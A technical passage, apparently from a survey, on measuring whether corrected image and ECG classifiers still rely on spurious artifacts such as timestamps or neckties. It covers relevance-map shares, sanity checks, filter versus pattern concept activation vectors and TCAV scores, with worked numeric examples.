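The relevance map depends on which class output it explains. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, advise using images that contain the suspected artifact and explaining the class that the artifact accompanies. For the timestamp, that means explaining the melanoma output, even on images of benign lesions. Explaining whichever class each model predicts would make the comparison unfair, because the uncorrected model may predict melanoma for a timestamped mole and the corrected model may predict a mole, so the two maps would explain different outputs.

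Even when a map is computed for the right class, it may not be specific to that class. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) applied LRP to a VGG16 network on photographs containing objects of two classes and obtained almost the same map for both. A contrastive version of LRP highlighted only the zebra when applied to the class "zebra". If the same happens in a skin lesion classifier, high relevance on the timestamp shows that the network responds to it, but not that the response favours melanoma. The false positive rate for melanoma, or the paired change in the melanoma output, can show whether it does.

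Yang and Kim average only over correctly classified images, which keeps the classifier's errors out of the comparison. In a test of reliance, though, this excludes the most informative cases, the benign lesions misclassified as malignant because of the timestamp. Correction also changes which images are classified correctly, so the averages before and after it cover different images. A fixed set of artifact-inserted images from all classes avoids both problems.

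The result can also depend on how the shares are averaged across images. Suppose the artifact has 2 of 10 units of relevance in one image and 45 of 90 in another. The mean of the two shares is (20% + 50%)/2 = 35%. Dividing the summed artifact relevance by the summed total relevance gives 47/100 = 47%, which is higher because the second image has more total relevance and so more weight. The mean of the shares is probably the better default because it weights every image equally.

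The artifact's share of the relevance also needs a baseline, and the easiest is the mask's share of the image area. If 30% of the relevance falls on the artifact, that is six times its area share when the mask covers 5% of the pixels, but only half when it covers 60%. The baseline matters most for large artifacts. When a microscope's round field of view just touches the sides of a square image, the black corners cover 1 − π/4, or 21%, of the image, so 21% of the relevance would fall on them even if it were spread evenly.

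A good classifier that doesn't rely on the artifact, however, concentrates on the lesion and gives an empty corner much less relevance than the corner's share of the image area. When paired images are available, the relevance in the same region of the clean image is a stricter baseline. Suppose a timestamp covers 5% of the image, and the corner holds 1% of the relevance without it and 5% with it. The ratio of relevance to area is exactly 1, but the timestamp has multiplied the corner's relevance by five.

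Masks work the same way for time series. In the ECG experiment, Pahde and colleagues use a mask over time to compute the percentage of relevance in the first second, where they had inserted the constant signal. A mask covering that second in all twelve leads takes up 10% of the ten-second recording, so 30% of the relevance would be three times its area share. A mask covering only the affected lead takes up 1/120 of the recording, so 30% would be 36 times its share. The wider mask also counts relevance on genuine heartbeats in the other eleven leads, so the narrow one seems better whenever the affected lead is known.

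The denominator, total relevance, can also change. Suppose the artifact has 30 units of relevance before correction and the rest of the image has 70. After correction, the artifact still has 30 and the rest has 170. The artifact's share has fallen from 30% to 15%, although it contributes as much as before. Other evidence now outweighs the artifact more easily, which is useful, but the model hasn't stopped using it. If the figures after correction are instead 15 and 35, the artifact's relevance has halved but its share is still 30%.

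The relevance inside the mask isn't reliable on its own either, because under LRP the total relevance depends on the size of the output. A corrected model that is only less confident will have less relevance everywhere. It is best to report the share together with the relevance inside the mask, the relevance outside it and the class output.

### Testing the maps on models with known dependencies

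All this assumes that relevance falls on the features a model uses. In *Unifying VXAI*, a review that sorts 362 publications with measures for evaluating explanations into 41 groups, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that when a map looks odd, a viewer cannot tell whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. A map that looks right can also mislead. In *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, Stefanowski (2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations for photographs of animals. Their choices correlated strongly in some cases with the features they expected to matter, such as a tiger's stripes. People may similarly approve of a map from a corrected skin classifier because it highlights the lesion, whether or not the classifier uses the lesion.

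Researchers therefore test the methods on models whose dependencies they know. In an early test, described in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, which made the features it had learned irrelevant. According to Yang and Kim, some methods still produced visually identical maps before and after the replacement. Such a method is unlikely to distinguish a corrected network from an uncorrected one.

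*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) is among the papers that criticise the test. A useless method can pass, because a method that returned random noise would produce completely different maps when the weights changed. The test also randomises layers from the output downwards. While the lower layers are intact, they still respond strongly to the same edges and textures, so some resemblance between the maps is to be expected. Failing the test is still a bad sign for a method, but passing is only weak evidence in its favour, and the degree of change is a poor basis for ranking methods.

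Yang and Kim's benchmark, BAM (Benchmarking Attribution Methods), compares amounts of relevance instead. It uses their photographs of scenes with objects pasted in, and makes three comparisons for which the right direction is known.

The first compares two classifiers on the same images, one trained to name the object and the other to name the scene. The object should get much more relevance in the object classifier. Grad-CAM showed the largest difference of the relevance maps, and only TCAV, which makes no map, did better. Yang and Kim repeated the comparison with their scene classifiers, which were trained with dogs in some or all of the classes. As more classes had dogs, the dog had less effect on accuracy. The Grad-CAM and TCAV results closely followed this decline, while those of the other methods changed far less. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, showed the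 dog's outline throughout.

The second comparison uses a single scene classifier and pairs of images with and without an object. The object is uninformative and hides part of the scene, so its region should get less relevance in the image with the object than in the one without. A random choice would meet this expectation in about 50% of pairs. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient met it most often.

The third uses the adjusted dog, which barely changes a classifier's output, so the relevance of its region should hardly change either. But in over 80% of the images, most methods other than Grad-CAM and the plain gradient gave the dog much more relevance than the scene behind it. Yang and Kim suspect this happens because some methods, including Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, multiply by the pixel values.

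This third result is the most worrying for artifact relevance, because a perfectly corrected model should treat a timestamp much as that classifier treats the dog. Two limitations of the study make it less worrying. Yang and Kim kept only positive relevance, so a dog whose pixels raise and lower the output by equal amounts would look important even in a faultless map, which may explain some of the 80%. They also did not test LRP itself. The result for Gradient×Input carries over to LRP-0, but we don't know how the composite rules would have performed.

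### Maps and spurious cues

Adebayo and colleagues returned to the subject in 2022 to ask whether explanations can reveal that a model relies on an artifact the user hasn't been told about. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, one class carried a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check each model's behaviour, they took images without the artifact that the model assigned to other classes, inserted the artifact and recorded how often the model switched to the favoured class. They counted a model as reliant if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every class and artifact.

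They then compared maps from reliant and normal models, using the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image), Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation. When the artifact was known and visible, like the tag or the stripes, the maps could reveal the reliance. They were less effective for the blur. When the artifact was unknown and the available images did not contain it, the maps gave no conclusive sign of reliance. The methods were also prone to false alarms, producing maps that suggested reliance in models that did not rely on the artifact.

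In a study with even more discouraging results, 200 participants saw a model's predictions with or without explanations and rated how likely they would be to recommend the model for use. Participants who had not been warned about possible artifacts could not detect the model's reliance on them with any of the methods. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV helped, and only for visible artifacts. SmoothGrad was the only kind of relevance map tested in this part of the study.

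Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the measures behind the negative results were at fault. Adebayo and colleagues had compared maps by structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. Cardozo and colleagues made an ideal map, which highlights a stripe exactly when the model relies on it, and a map of pure noise. On the measure for detecting known artifacts, where higher is better, the ideal map scored 1.000 and the noise 0.965. On the measure for false alarms, where lower is better, the ideal map scored 0.990 and the noise 0.996. Because noise scored nearly as well as a perfect explanation, these measures are not much use for judging maps that fall between the two.

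Their alternative replaces the human viewer with a classifier. For each artifact, they trained 200 models on simple drawings of shapes, 100 that relied on the artifact and 100 that did not. They then trained a classifier to tell whether a map came from a model that relied on the artifact, using maps from 70 models of each kind, and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

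| Artifact | All images | Favoured class, with artifact | Other classes, without artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 90% | 59% |
| Stripe | 83% | 96% | 69% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 87% | 61% |

The maps therefore contain information about reliance, some of it even when the artifact is not in the image. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often cannot see this information. A computed share of relevance does not depend on what people can see. But the classifier could use any pattern anywhere in the map, so its success does not establish that the total relevance inside the mask is the right quantity to compute.

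The dispute is mainly about unknown artifacts. After a correction, the artifact is known, someone has usually outlined it, and the images contain it. Adebayo and colleagues found that maps worked for visible artifacts under these conditions. False alarms remain a problem. A corrected model may still show relevance on a timestamp it no longer uses, only because the timestamp has sharp edges and bright pixels.

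A model trained without the artifact is a useful control here, as it is for accuracy. Suppose 8% of that model's relevance falls on an inserted timestamp, compared with 40% for the uncorrected model and 9% for the corrected one. The correction has then removed 31 of the 32 percentage points of excess relevance. Without the control, the remaining 9% would look like a partial failure.

### Using relevance maps to evaluate bias removal

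Sztukiewicz, Stępka and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Relationship Between Debiasing and Artifact Removal using Saliency Maps*, used relevance maps to compare methods for making classifiers fairer. Their ResNet50 networks classified photographs by whether the person was smiling. The artifact was a necktie or, in a second set of experiments, a hat. In CelebA, the dataset of celebrity faces they used, neckties are correlated with being male, so a network that relies on them may treat men and women differently.

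They selected training images to set the correlation between neckties and smiling at five levels from 0 to 0.8, trained an uncorrected model at each level and corrected it with a separate set of images that had the same correlation. In the test set, neckties and smiling were balanced. They made the maps with both LRP and Integrated Gradients, drew a rectangle around the area where a necktie would be and computed four measures:

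- *Rectangle Relevance Fraction* (RRF) is the sum of relevance in the rectangle divided by the sum over the image.
- *Average Difference in Region* (ADR) is the uncorrected model's relevance minus the corrected model's, averaged over the pixels in the rectangle.
- *Decreased Intensity Fraction* (DIF) is the fraction of pixels in the rectangle whose relevance is lower in the corrected model.
- *Rectangle Difference Distribution Testing* (RDDT) is 1 if a one-sided t-test across images finds that mean relevance in the rectangle fell, with p < 0.01, and 0 otherwise.

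Relevance elsewhere in the image doesn't affect ADR and DIF, so they cannot improve merely because that relevance grew, as a share can. Unlike RRF, they depend on the overall scale of the relevance, so the measures complement each other. RDDT doesn't measure the size of a reduction, and with enough images even a tiny one will be significant.

The formulas don't use absolute values, which can reverse their meaning. Suppose a rectangle of four pixels has relevance 5, 3, 2 and −6 before correction and 1, 1, 1 and 0 after it. Total absolute relevance falls from 16 to 3, an average drop of 3.25 per pixel. But ADR is only (4 + 2 + 1 − 6)/4 = 0.25, because the change from −6 to 0 counts as an increase. In their maps of smiling people with neckties, the necktie had strongly negative relevance in the uncorrected model, which fits Stefanowski's remark that the models consistently misclassified people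 with neckties as not smiling. A correction that removed this effect would lower ADR on those images.

They tested five corrections. One only moves the threshold above which the model reports a smile. Two fine-tune the network against an adversary to improve fairness. The last two, RR-ClArC and the related method A-ClArC, have no fairness objective. They measured fairness by equalized odds, here the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate between people with and without neckties.

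Moving the threshold left the maps unchanged because it does not alter the network, which makes it a useful check that the measures don't register a change where there is none. The other methods generally reduced relevance in the rectangle, and most methods also narrowed the fairness gap. RR-ClArC and A-ClArC changed the averaged maps most visibly but reduced accuracy somewhat. In maps averaged over 128 images, RR-ClArC removed almost all relevance from the necktie area. The important exception was people with neckties who were not smiling, the group in which the uncorrected model had relied on the area most conspicuously.

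Sztukiewicz and colleagues conclude that shifting relevance away from the artifact goes along with fairer predictions, and vice versa. The results are plausible but give limited support for this. They are plots for a handful of methods, with no measure of how closely relevance and fairness move together, and the threshold method changes predictions without changing relevance at all. The conclusions were the same for both kinds of map, which is somewhat reassuring, but the scale differed. For neckties, the plots of RRF extend to about 0.25 with LRP and about 0.15 with Integrated Gradients.

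## Finding the artifact's direction inside the network

Concept sensitivity is the rate at which a class output changes as the activations move along the artifact's concept activation vector (CAV). Unlike artifact relevance, it needs no mask, but it will be wrong if the CAV points in the wrong direction. The most common way of computing a CAV often gives a direction far from the one in which the artifact moves the activations.

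### Fitting a CAV

Fitting takes three steps:

1. Choose a layer.
2. Run images with and without the artifact through the network and record their activations at that layer.
3. Compute a direction that points from the activations without the artifact to those with it.

There is no settled rule for the first step, choosing a layer. Early layers tend to respond to colours and edges, and later ones to whole objects such as band-aids. Dreyer and colleagues used the last convolutional layer of each network, but they say this may not always be the best choice and that the question remains open.

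The artifact's estimated direction depends as much on the images without the artifact as on those with it. Suppose clean melanomas have mean activations of (4, 1), clean images of other lesions have (1, 1), and a timestamp adds (0, 2). Timestamped melanomas then average (4, 3). Subtracting the mean for clean melanomas gives (0, 2), which is the timestamp's effect alone. Subtracting the mean for a clean set in which 90% of the images show other lesions gives (4, 3) − (1.3, 1) = (2.7, 2), which reflects melanoma more than the timestamp. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) therefore recommends taking both sets of images from the same class.

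Even within a class, photographs with band-aids may differ from the others in lighting or skin tone. To avoid this, Bareeva and colleagues took 1,000 clean images from the classes associated with each ISIC2019 artifact and pasted the artifact into copies of them, so that both groups contained the same lesions. For comparison, they also fitted CAVs on subsets of the dataset, using images that already contained the artifact.

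### Filter and pattern CAVs

For the third step, give each image a label $t_i$ of +1 if it contains the artifact and −1 if it doesn't. A filter CAV is the list of weights of a linear classifier that predicts this label from the activations. With ridge regression, the weights are the solution of

$$\min_{h,\,b} \; \sum_i \big(t_i - h^{\top}a(x_i) - b\big)^2 + \rho\,\|h\|^2,$$

where *b* is a constant and ρ sets a penalty on large weights. Researchers more often use a linear support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. Lasso and logistic regression are other options.

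A pattern CAV reverses the regression and predicts the activations from the label:

$$\min_{h,\,b} \; \sum_i \big\|a(x_i) - t_i h - b\big\|^2 .$$

Here *b* is a list of *m* numbers. The solution points along the difference between the two group means:

$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{\text{with}} a(x_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{\text{without}} a(x_i).$$

Researchers usually scale either kind of CAV to length 1. The pattern CAV has no settings to tune and needs no classifier. *FastCAV* (2025) uses the vector from the mean of all the images to the mean of those with the concept. This vector has the same direction as the pattern CAV because the overall mean lies on the line between the means of the images with and without the concept. *ConEx* (2026) also uses the difference of means and credits Martin and Weller (2019) with showing that it is more robust than an SVM.

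The two kinds of CAV differ in how they treat variation unrelated to the artifact. If ρ is negligible, the ridge solution points along $\Sigma^{-1}h^{\text{pat}}$, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group. The classifier gives less weight to activations that vary a lot for other reasons, and it combines activations so that their shared variation cancels out. This helps it predict the label but turns the weights away from the artifact's direction. If ρ is very large, the ridge solution turns back towards the pattern CAV. The direction of a filter CAV therefore depends on ρ, which researchers typically choose for other reasons.

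### A false sensitivity in two dimensions

Pahde and colleagues add noise to their two-dimensional example to see how it affects the CAVs. The artifact's direction is (1, 1) and the head's weights are (1, −1), so the true sensitivity is zero. As before, clean images average (2, 0) and images with the artifact average (3, 1). Each activation has independent noise with variance 0.5, and the second activation has extra noise with variance 1. This extra noise lies at 45° to the artifact's direction, so the noise is correlated in the sense that it moves an image along that direction and across it at the same time.

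The pattern CAV is (3, 1) − (2, 0) = (1, 1), and the measured sensitivity is

$$(1,-1)\cdot(1,1) = 1 - 1 = 0,$$

which is correct. For the filter CAV, divide each component of (1, 1) by the total variance of that activation:

$$\left(\frac{1}{0.5},\; \frac{1}{1.5}\right) = \left(2,\; \tfrac{2}{3}\right) \propto (3,1), \qquad (1,-1)\cdot(3,1) = 3 - 1 = 2.$$

According to the filter CAV, the artifact raises the output in every image, although it has no effect in any. If the extra noise were in the first activation instead, the filter CAV would be (1, 3) and the sensitivity −2, so the sign depends entirely on which activation has the extra noise.

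The classifier's direction is (3, 1) because it separates the groups better, relative to the noise, than (1, 1) does. Along (1, 1), the artifact shifts the mean by 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of √2, so the groups are 1.41 standard deviations apart. Along (3, 1), the shift is 4 and the standard deviation is √(9 × 0.5 + 1.5) = √6, so the groups are 1.63 standard deviations apart.

Pahde and colleagues derive how far the filter CAV turns in general. If σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise and φ is the angle between the artifact's direction and the extra noise, it turns by an angle θ with

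$$\tan\theta = \frac{\sin\varphi\,\cos\varphi}{\sigma^2 + \sin^2\varphi}.$$

In the example, this is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 27°. With σ² = 0.01 and φ = 10°, the error is 77°, so the filter CAV is almost at right angles to the artifact's direction.

Differences in scale cause a similar error. If an artifact lies along (1, 1) with equal noise in both activations, multiplying the first activation by 10 changes both the artifact's direction and the pattern CAV to (10, 1). The filter CAV becomes (0.1, 1), because an activation with larger values needs a smaller weight. Rescaling the activations before fitting reduces the problem, though Pahde and colleagues found that pattern CAVs still followed the artifact more closely than filter CAVs.

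### Comparing the CAV with paired images

With paired images, researchers can observe how the artifact moves the activations of a real network. The paired reference direction for image *i* is

$$d_i = a(x_i^+) - a(x_i^-).$$

It is a sensible standard because, for small changes, $\nabla_a \tilde f(a(x_i^-)) \cdot d_i$ is approximately the change in the output when the artifact is inserted. Cosine similarity measures how well a CAV agrees with it:

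$$\cos(h, d_i) = \frac{h^{\top} d_i}{\|h\|\,\|d_i\|}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at a right angle and −1 for vectors in opposite directions. In ResNet18, Bareeva and colleagues averaged it over all pairs for two artifacts, the green box in FunnyBirds and the reflection in ISIC2019. They used SVMs to compute the filter CAVs.

| Artifact | Images used for fitting | Pattern CAV | Filter CAV |
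|---|---|---|---|
| Green box | generated pairs | 0.824 | 0.101 |
| Green box | ordinary subset | 0.563 | 0.042 |
| Reflection | generated pairs | 0.617 | 0.343 |
| Reflection | ordinary subset | 0.469 | 0.328 |

The comparison on generated pairs favours the pattern CAV by construction. The difference of means over pairs equals the mean of the paired changes, so if the same pairs are used for fitting and testing, the pattern CAV is the average of the directions it is tested against. In that case, the score of 0.824 mostly shows that the green box moves the activations in a similar direction in every image. The pattern CAV is also clearly better on the ordinary subsets, which give a fairer comparison.

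In EfficientNet-B0, the filter CAV had a higher similarity than the pattern CAV for all three natural artifacts in ISIC2019 when both were fitted on ordinary subsets: 0.424 against 0.332 for reflections, 0.080 against −0.077 for band-aids and 0.056 against −0.012 for skin markers. With similarities this low, neither CAV is usable for band-aids or skin markers, and a negative one could give the sensitivity the wrong sign. The choice of images mattered more in this network than the choice of formula. When fitted on generated pairs, the pattern CAV reached 0.454 for band-aids and 0.440 for skin markers.

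The average cosine over single pairs can be low even when the CAV matches the mean change. If one pair changes by (1, 0) and another by (0, 1), a CAV along (1, 1) has a cosine of 0.71 with each change but 1 with their mean. Dreyer and colleagues report both measures. In VGG16, pattern CAVs had a similarity of over 0.9 with the mean change, while CAVs from classifiers had less than 0.6. The averages over single images were generally lower, partly because the artifact hardly changes some images, such as when a black timestamp is on a dark background.

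They also looked at relevance maps of $h^{\top}a(x)$, the kind researchers use to compute masks. For three of their four datasets, the maps highlighted the artifact about equally well for every kind of CAV, even though the CAVs differed in alignment. A map that highlights the timestamp is therefore weak evidence that the CAV points in the right direction.

Pahde and colleagues also compared CAVs by using them to correct a model, a test that doesn't depend on cosine similarity. The uncorrected VGG16 had an accuracy of 0.28 on timestamped images. RR-ClArC, which penalises the gradient along a CAV, raised this to 0.69 with a pattern CAV but only to between 0.30 and 0.37 with four kinds of filter CAV, so correcting with a filter CAV left most of the reliance on the timestamp in place.

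### Telling whether the artifact is present

Filter CAVs are better than pattern CAVs at detecting whether an image contains the artifact. In the two-dimensional example, the AUROC of the score $h^{\top}a(x)$ is 0.88 for the filter CAV and 0.84 for the pattern CAV. Pahde and colleagues found the same ordering in real networks and recommend filter CAVs for detection. Bareeva and colleagues used both kinds in their reactive correction, which projects out a pattern CAV but uses an SVM, a filter CAV, to decide which images contain the artifact. These SVMs classified 88.6% to 100% of held-out images correctly.

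However, high detection accuracy does not show that the direction represents the artifact. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear classifiers to detect 148 kinds of object from the activations of a ResNet50. For each object, such as a horse, they collected images without horses that the classifier had mistaken for horse images, then trained a second classifier with these in place of the real horse images. Although trained without images of the object, the second classifiers detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the first classifiers and 50% for guessing. The two CAVs for an object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, so much of what the first classifiers had learned was probably grass, roads and other surroundings.

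Pattern CAVs did not solve this problem. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found them surprisingly similar to the filter CAVs, which is hard to reconcile with the low similarities of filter CAVs in the table above. The similarity may be due to training on only 100 images per object in a layer with many thousands of activations. That is too few images for a classifier to learn how the noise is correlated, and without that its weights should stay close to the difference of means. In any case, a difference of means includes everything that differs between the two groups of images, whether or not it is the artifact.

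### Entangled concepts

Some of this overlap comes from the images used for fitting, and some from the network itself. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied the overlap with Elements, a synthetic dataset of coloured and textured shapes. In one version, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely, and the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" were not positively related. In a second, only triangles could be red, and the two CAVs were slightly similar. In a third, red and triangles always occurred together, and the two CAVs were almost as similar to each other as repeated CAVs for the same concept.

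The overlap also affected the measured sensitivities. For the class "striped triangles", the network trained on the second version appeared sensitive to red as well as to stripes and triangles. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it was unlikely to be using red, because colour had no part in the definition of the class and the network recognised all 2,374 striped triangles in the test set. That seems reasonable, but perfect accuracy doesn't exclude a slight reliance on red, and images of striped red squares would have tested for it directly.

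The negative examples can also create an overlap. Nicolson and colleagues fitted CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. When they used random images as negatives, the classifiers were right only 50–65% of the time. Using images labelled as lacking the feature raised this to 60–75%, but the CAVs for opposite features were then often the most similar pairs. The researchers suspect this happened because opposite features shared negative images, and they decided not to interpret either set of CAVs.

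A simple check is to fit CAVs for related concepts and compute the cosine similarity of each pair. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, did this for pattern CAVs on CelebA and found groups of concepts, such as smiling and high cheekbones, whose CAVs pointed in similar directions. Their remedy adds a penalty that pushes the CAVs towards right angles:

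$$L_{\text{orth}} = \big\|CC^{\top} - I\big\|_F^2 .$$

The rows of *C* are the CAVs, scaled to length 1, so $CC^{\top}$ contains their cosine similarities. *I* is the identity matrix, and the norm adds up the squared differences. In the experiments, the CAVs became almost perfectly orthogonal, and the AUROC for detecting each concept hardly fell.

But the concepts' true directions may not be orthogonal. Suppose inserting a necktie moves the activations along (0.6, 0.8), and the beard CAV and the head's gradient are both (1, 0). The true sensitivity to neckties is then 0.6. Turning the necktie CAV to (0, 1) makes it orthogonal to the beard CAV but reduces the measured sensitivity to 0. A stable AUROC would not reveal this error, because it measures how well the CAV detects neckties. Orthogonal CAVs are useful for changing one concept without changing the others, but the paired reference direction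 is a better guide for measuring reliance.

Paired images remove the overlap that comes from fitting, but the artifact and the class can still overlap inside the network. Bareeva and colleagues trained their ResNet18 to predict one class of bird whenever the green box was present. Clean images of that class then scored high along the box's CAV, even though it was fitted to generated pairs. The network seems to represent the box partly as evidence for the class. Sensitivity along this direction still shows that inserting the box would change the output, but not that the direction is specific to boxes.

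### Disagreement between layers

A CAV describes a single layer, and the same artifact may have no equivalent direction in the next one. Suppose the artifact raises an activation by 1 and the next step is a ReLU. If the activation rises from 2 to 3 in one image, it is still 1 higher after the ReLU. If it rises from −3 to −2 in another, the ReLU outputs 0 both times, so no single vector after the ReLU can match the effect on both images. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact agreement on all images requires the part of the network between the layers to be linear, apart from a possible component that repeats whenever its input shifts by exactly the CAV. They consider this condition unlikely to hold in practice.

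Disagreement between layers can reverse a conclusion. In an Elements network, the concept "cross" appeared to count in favour of the class "solid red squares" at one layer and against it at the next. Classifiers could detect the shapes with over 93% accuracy at every layer, so the reversal was not caused by a failure to encode them. In a ResNet50 trained to detect melanoma on ISIC2019, the CAV for rulers indicated a positive influence at one layer and a negative one at a later layer. The two CAVs' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one over the other.

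To see how common this is, Nicolson and colleagues computed $|2p - 1|$, where *p* is the share of layers that indicate a positive influence. The score is 1 if all layers give the same result and 0 if they split evenly. It averaged 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, but it was 0.5 or less for 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and 14% in ImageNet. They recommend fitting CAVs at several layers, which seems especially important after RR-ClArC because it reduces the sensitivity at one chosen layer, making a test at that layer the easiest to pass.

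### Position in the image

A convolutional layer computes a grid of activations for each of its channels, and a CAV can have a different weight at every position. Suppose one channel has two positions, and a timestamp adds (3, 0) to its activations when it is on the left of the image and (0, 3) when it is on the right. If all the images used for fitting have the timestamp on the left, the CAV is (1, 0), and a timestamp on the right scores zero.

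Nicolson and colleagues show this by computing the length of the CAV across channels at each position. In their melanoma network, the CAV for dark borders had large weights mainly at the top of the image. Flipping the images at random before fitting improved detection but made the weights only slightly more even. The network itself can also learn to use position. A network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left was sensitive to a CAV for stripes on the left, but often showed no significant sensitivity to one for stripes on the right.

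Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues remove the dependence on position by giving each channel the same weight everywhere, which is equivalent to summing the channel's activations over all positions before fitting the CAV. In the example, the CAV becomes (1, 1), and both timestamps score 3. CAVs for buildings had often depended on the upper corners of the image, perhaps as a sign of sky, and this change made that much less common. The method suits band-aids, which can appear anywhere, better than the dark corners of a microscope image, which have a fixed position.

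### Keeping or refitting the CAV after correction

After correcting a model, researchers can measure its sensitivity along the uncorrected model's CAV or fit a new one. With RR-ClArC, refitting on the same images gives the same pattern CAV at the chosen layer, because the activations there are frozen. The two CAVs can differ at later layers, which do change, and at any layer with RRR, which can change every layer.

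Keeping the old CAV can miss reliance that has moved to another direction. Refitting finds the new direction, but scaling the CAV to length 1 hides how far the artifact now moves the activations. In three invented cases, the artifact originally changes the activations by (2, 0), so the old CAV is (1, 0):

| After correction | Change due to artifact | Gradient | Sensitivity, old CAV | Sensitivity, refitted CAV | Change in output |
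|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The head ignores the artifact | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The artifact has moved | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| The artifact has almost vanished | (0.02, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

The old CAV wrongly indicates that the model doesn't rely on the artifact in the second case, and both CAVs make a successful correction look like a failure in the third. Multiplying the gradient by the unscaled paired change gives the right answer in all three. A refitted CAV is also less trustworthy when the artifact has almost vanished from the activations, because small accidental differences between the two groups of images can determine its direction. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that any CAV depends on the random choice of images.

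With P-ClArC, both the old CAV and a refitted one can fail to show whether the model still relies on the artifact. The projection removes all differences along *h*, so the output's sensitivity along the old CAV, measured at the activations entering the projection, is zero whether or not *h* was the right direction. Refitting on the projected activations also fails if *h* is a pattern CAV and the images are the same, because the projection removes exactly the difference between the group means. Suppose the artifact changes one image's activations by (2, 1) and another's by (2, −1). The pattern CAV points along (2, 0), and after the projection the changes are (0, 1) and (0, −1). Their mean is zero, so no new pattern CAV can be computed, yet the artifact still changes the activations of both images and may still change both outputs. Measuring the change separately for each pair, on images not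 used to fit *h*, would reveal this.

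## Computing and reading the TCAV score

Researchers can use a CAV to compute how strongly the head responds to the artifact's direction in each image, then summarise the results in a TCAV score.

### From a direction to a derivative

Take an image with activations $a(x)$ and move them a small distance ε along *h*. Dividing the resulting change in the output by ε, and letting ε shrink towards zero, gives the concept sensitivity:

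$$S(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{\tilde f(a(x) + \varepsilon h) - \tilde f(a(x))}{\varepsilon} = \sum_j \frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial a_j}\, h_j = \nabla_a \tilde f(a(x)) \cdot h .$$

The middle step uses the chain rule. The move changes activation *j* by $\varepsilon h_j$, and multiplying this by the partial derivative gives the resulting change in the output. The calculation takes one backward pass from the class output to the chosen layer and then a dot product.

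Suppose the head multiplies two activations, so that $\tilde f = a_1 a_2$ and the gradient is $(a_2, a_1)$. For an image with activations (2, 1) and *h* = (0.6, 0.8), the sensitivity is 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.2. A step of 0.1 along *h* raises the output from 2 to 2.225, a rate of 2.25, and a step of 0.01 gives a rate of 2.205. For another image with activations (−2, 1), the sensitivity is 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, so a small step in the same direction lowers the output.

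Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced the method and scale *h* to length 1, since doubling its length would double every sensitivity. They wanted one number for a whole class, whereas a relevance map explains a single picture. For a set of images *X*, this number is

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{\text{number of images in } X \text{ with } S(x) > 0}{\text{number of images in } X}.$$

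In the standard TCAV example, *X* contains photographs of zebras and the concept is stripes. A score of 0.9 means that moving the activations slightly towards "stripes" would raise the zebra output for 90% of the photographs.

### Which images, which output, which layer

Kim and colleagues compute the TCAV score over all images of the class whose output they are studying. Dreyer and colleagues and Pahde and colleagues evaluate corrections on images that contain the artifact. These sets are very different for the timestamp, which appears in only 1% of the melanoma images. A score over the melanoma class therefore mostly describes how the model would respond to the first faint trace of a timestamp, while a score over timestamped images describes how it would respond if an existing timestamp became slightly stronger. With an artifact-inserted test set, researchers can compute both scores on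 the same lesions by taking the gradient once at the clean image and once at the copy with the artifact inserted.

The output can be a probability or a logit, the raw class score from which the network computes the probabilities. Kim and colleagues use the logit. If $S_k$ is the sensitivity of the logit for class *k* and $p_k$ is its probability, the sensitivity of the probability for class *c* is

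$$p_c \Big( S_c - \sum_k p_k S_k \Big).$$

The sensitivity of the class probability can have the opposite sign to $S_c$, the sensitivity of the logit. Suppose melanoma and mole are the only two classes, each with probability 0.5, and moving along the timestamp's direction raises the melanoma logit at a rate of 1 and the mole logit at a rate of 2. The melanoma probability then changes at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 1.5) = −0.25. If this holds for every image, the TCAV score for melanoma is 1 with logits and 0 with probabilities. The predicted class depends on how the logits compare, so the sensitivity of the difference between two logits is also worth computing.

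Sensitivities can also cancel in the correction itself. If RR-ClArC penalised all classes at once by adding up their logits, sensitivities of 3 and −3 in two classes would give a penalty of zero. Dreyer and colleagues instead give each logit a random sign for each training image, which they found to work better. In this example, the penalty is then 0 or 36 with equal probability, or 18 on average.

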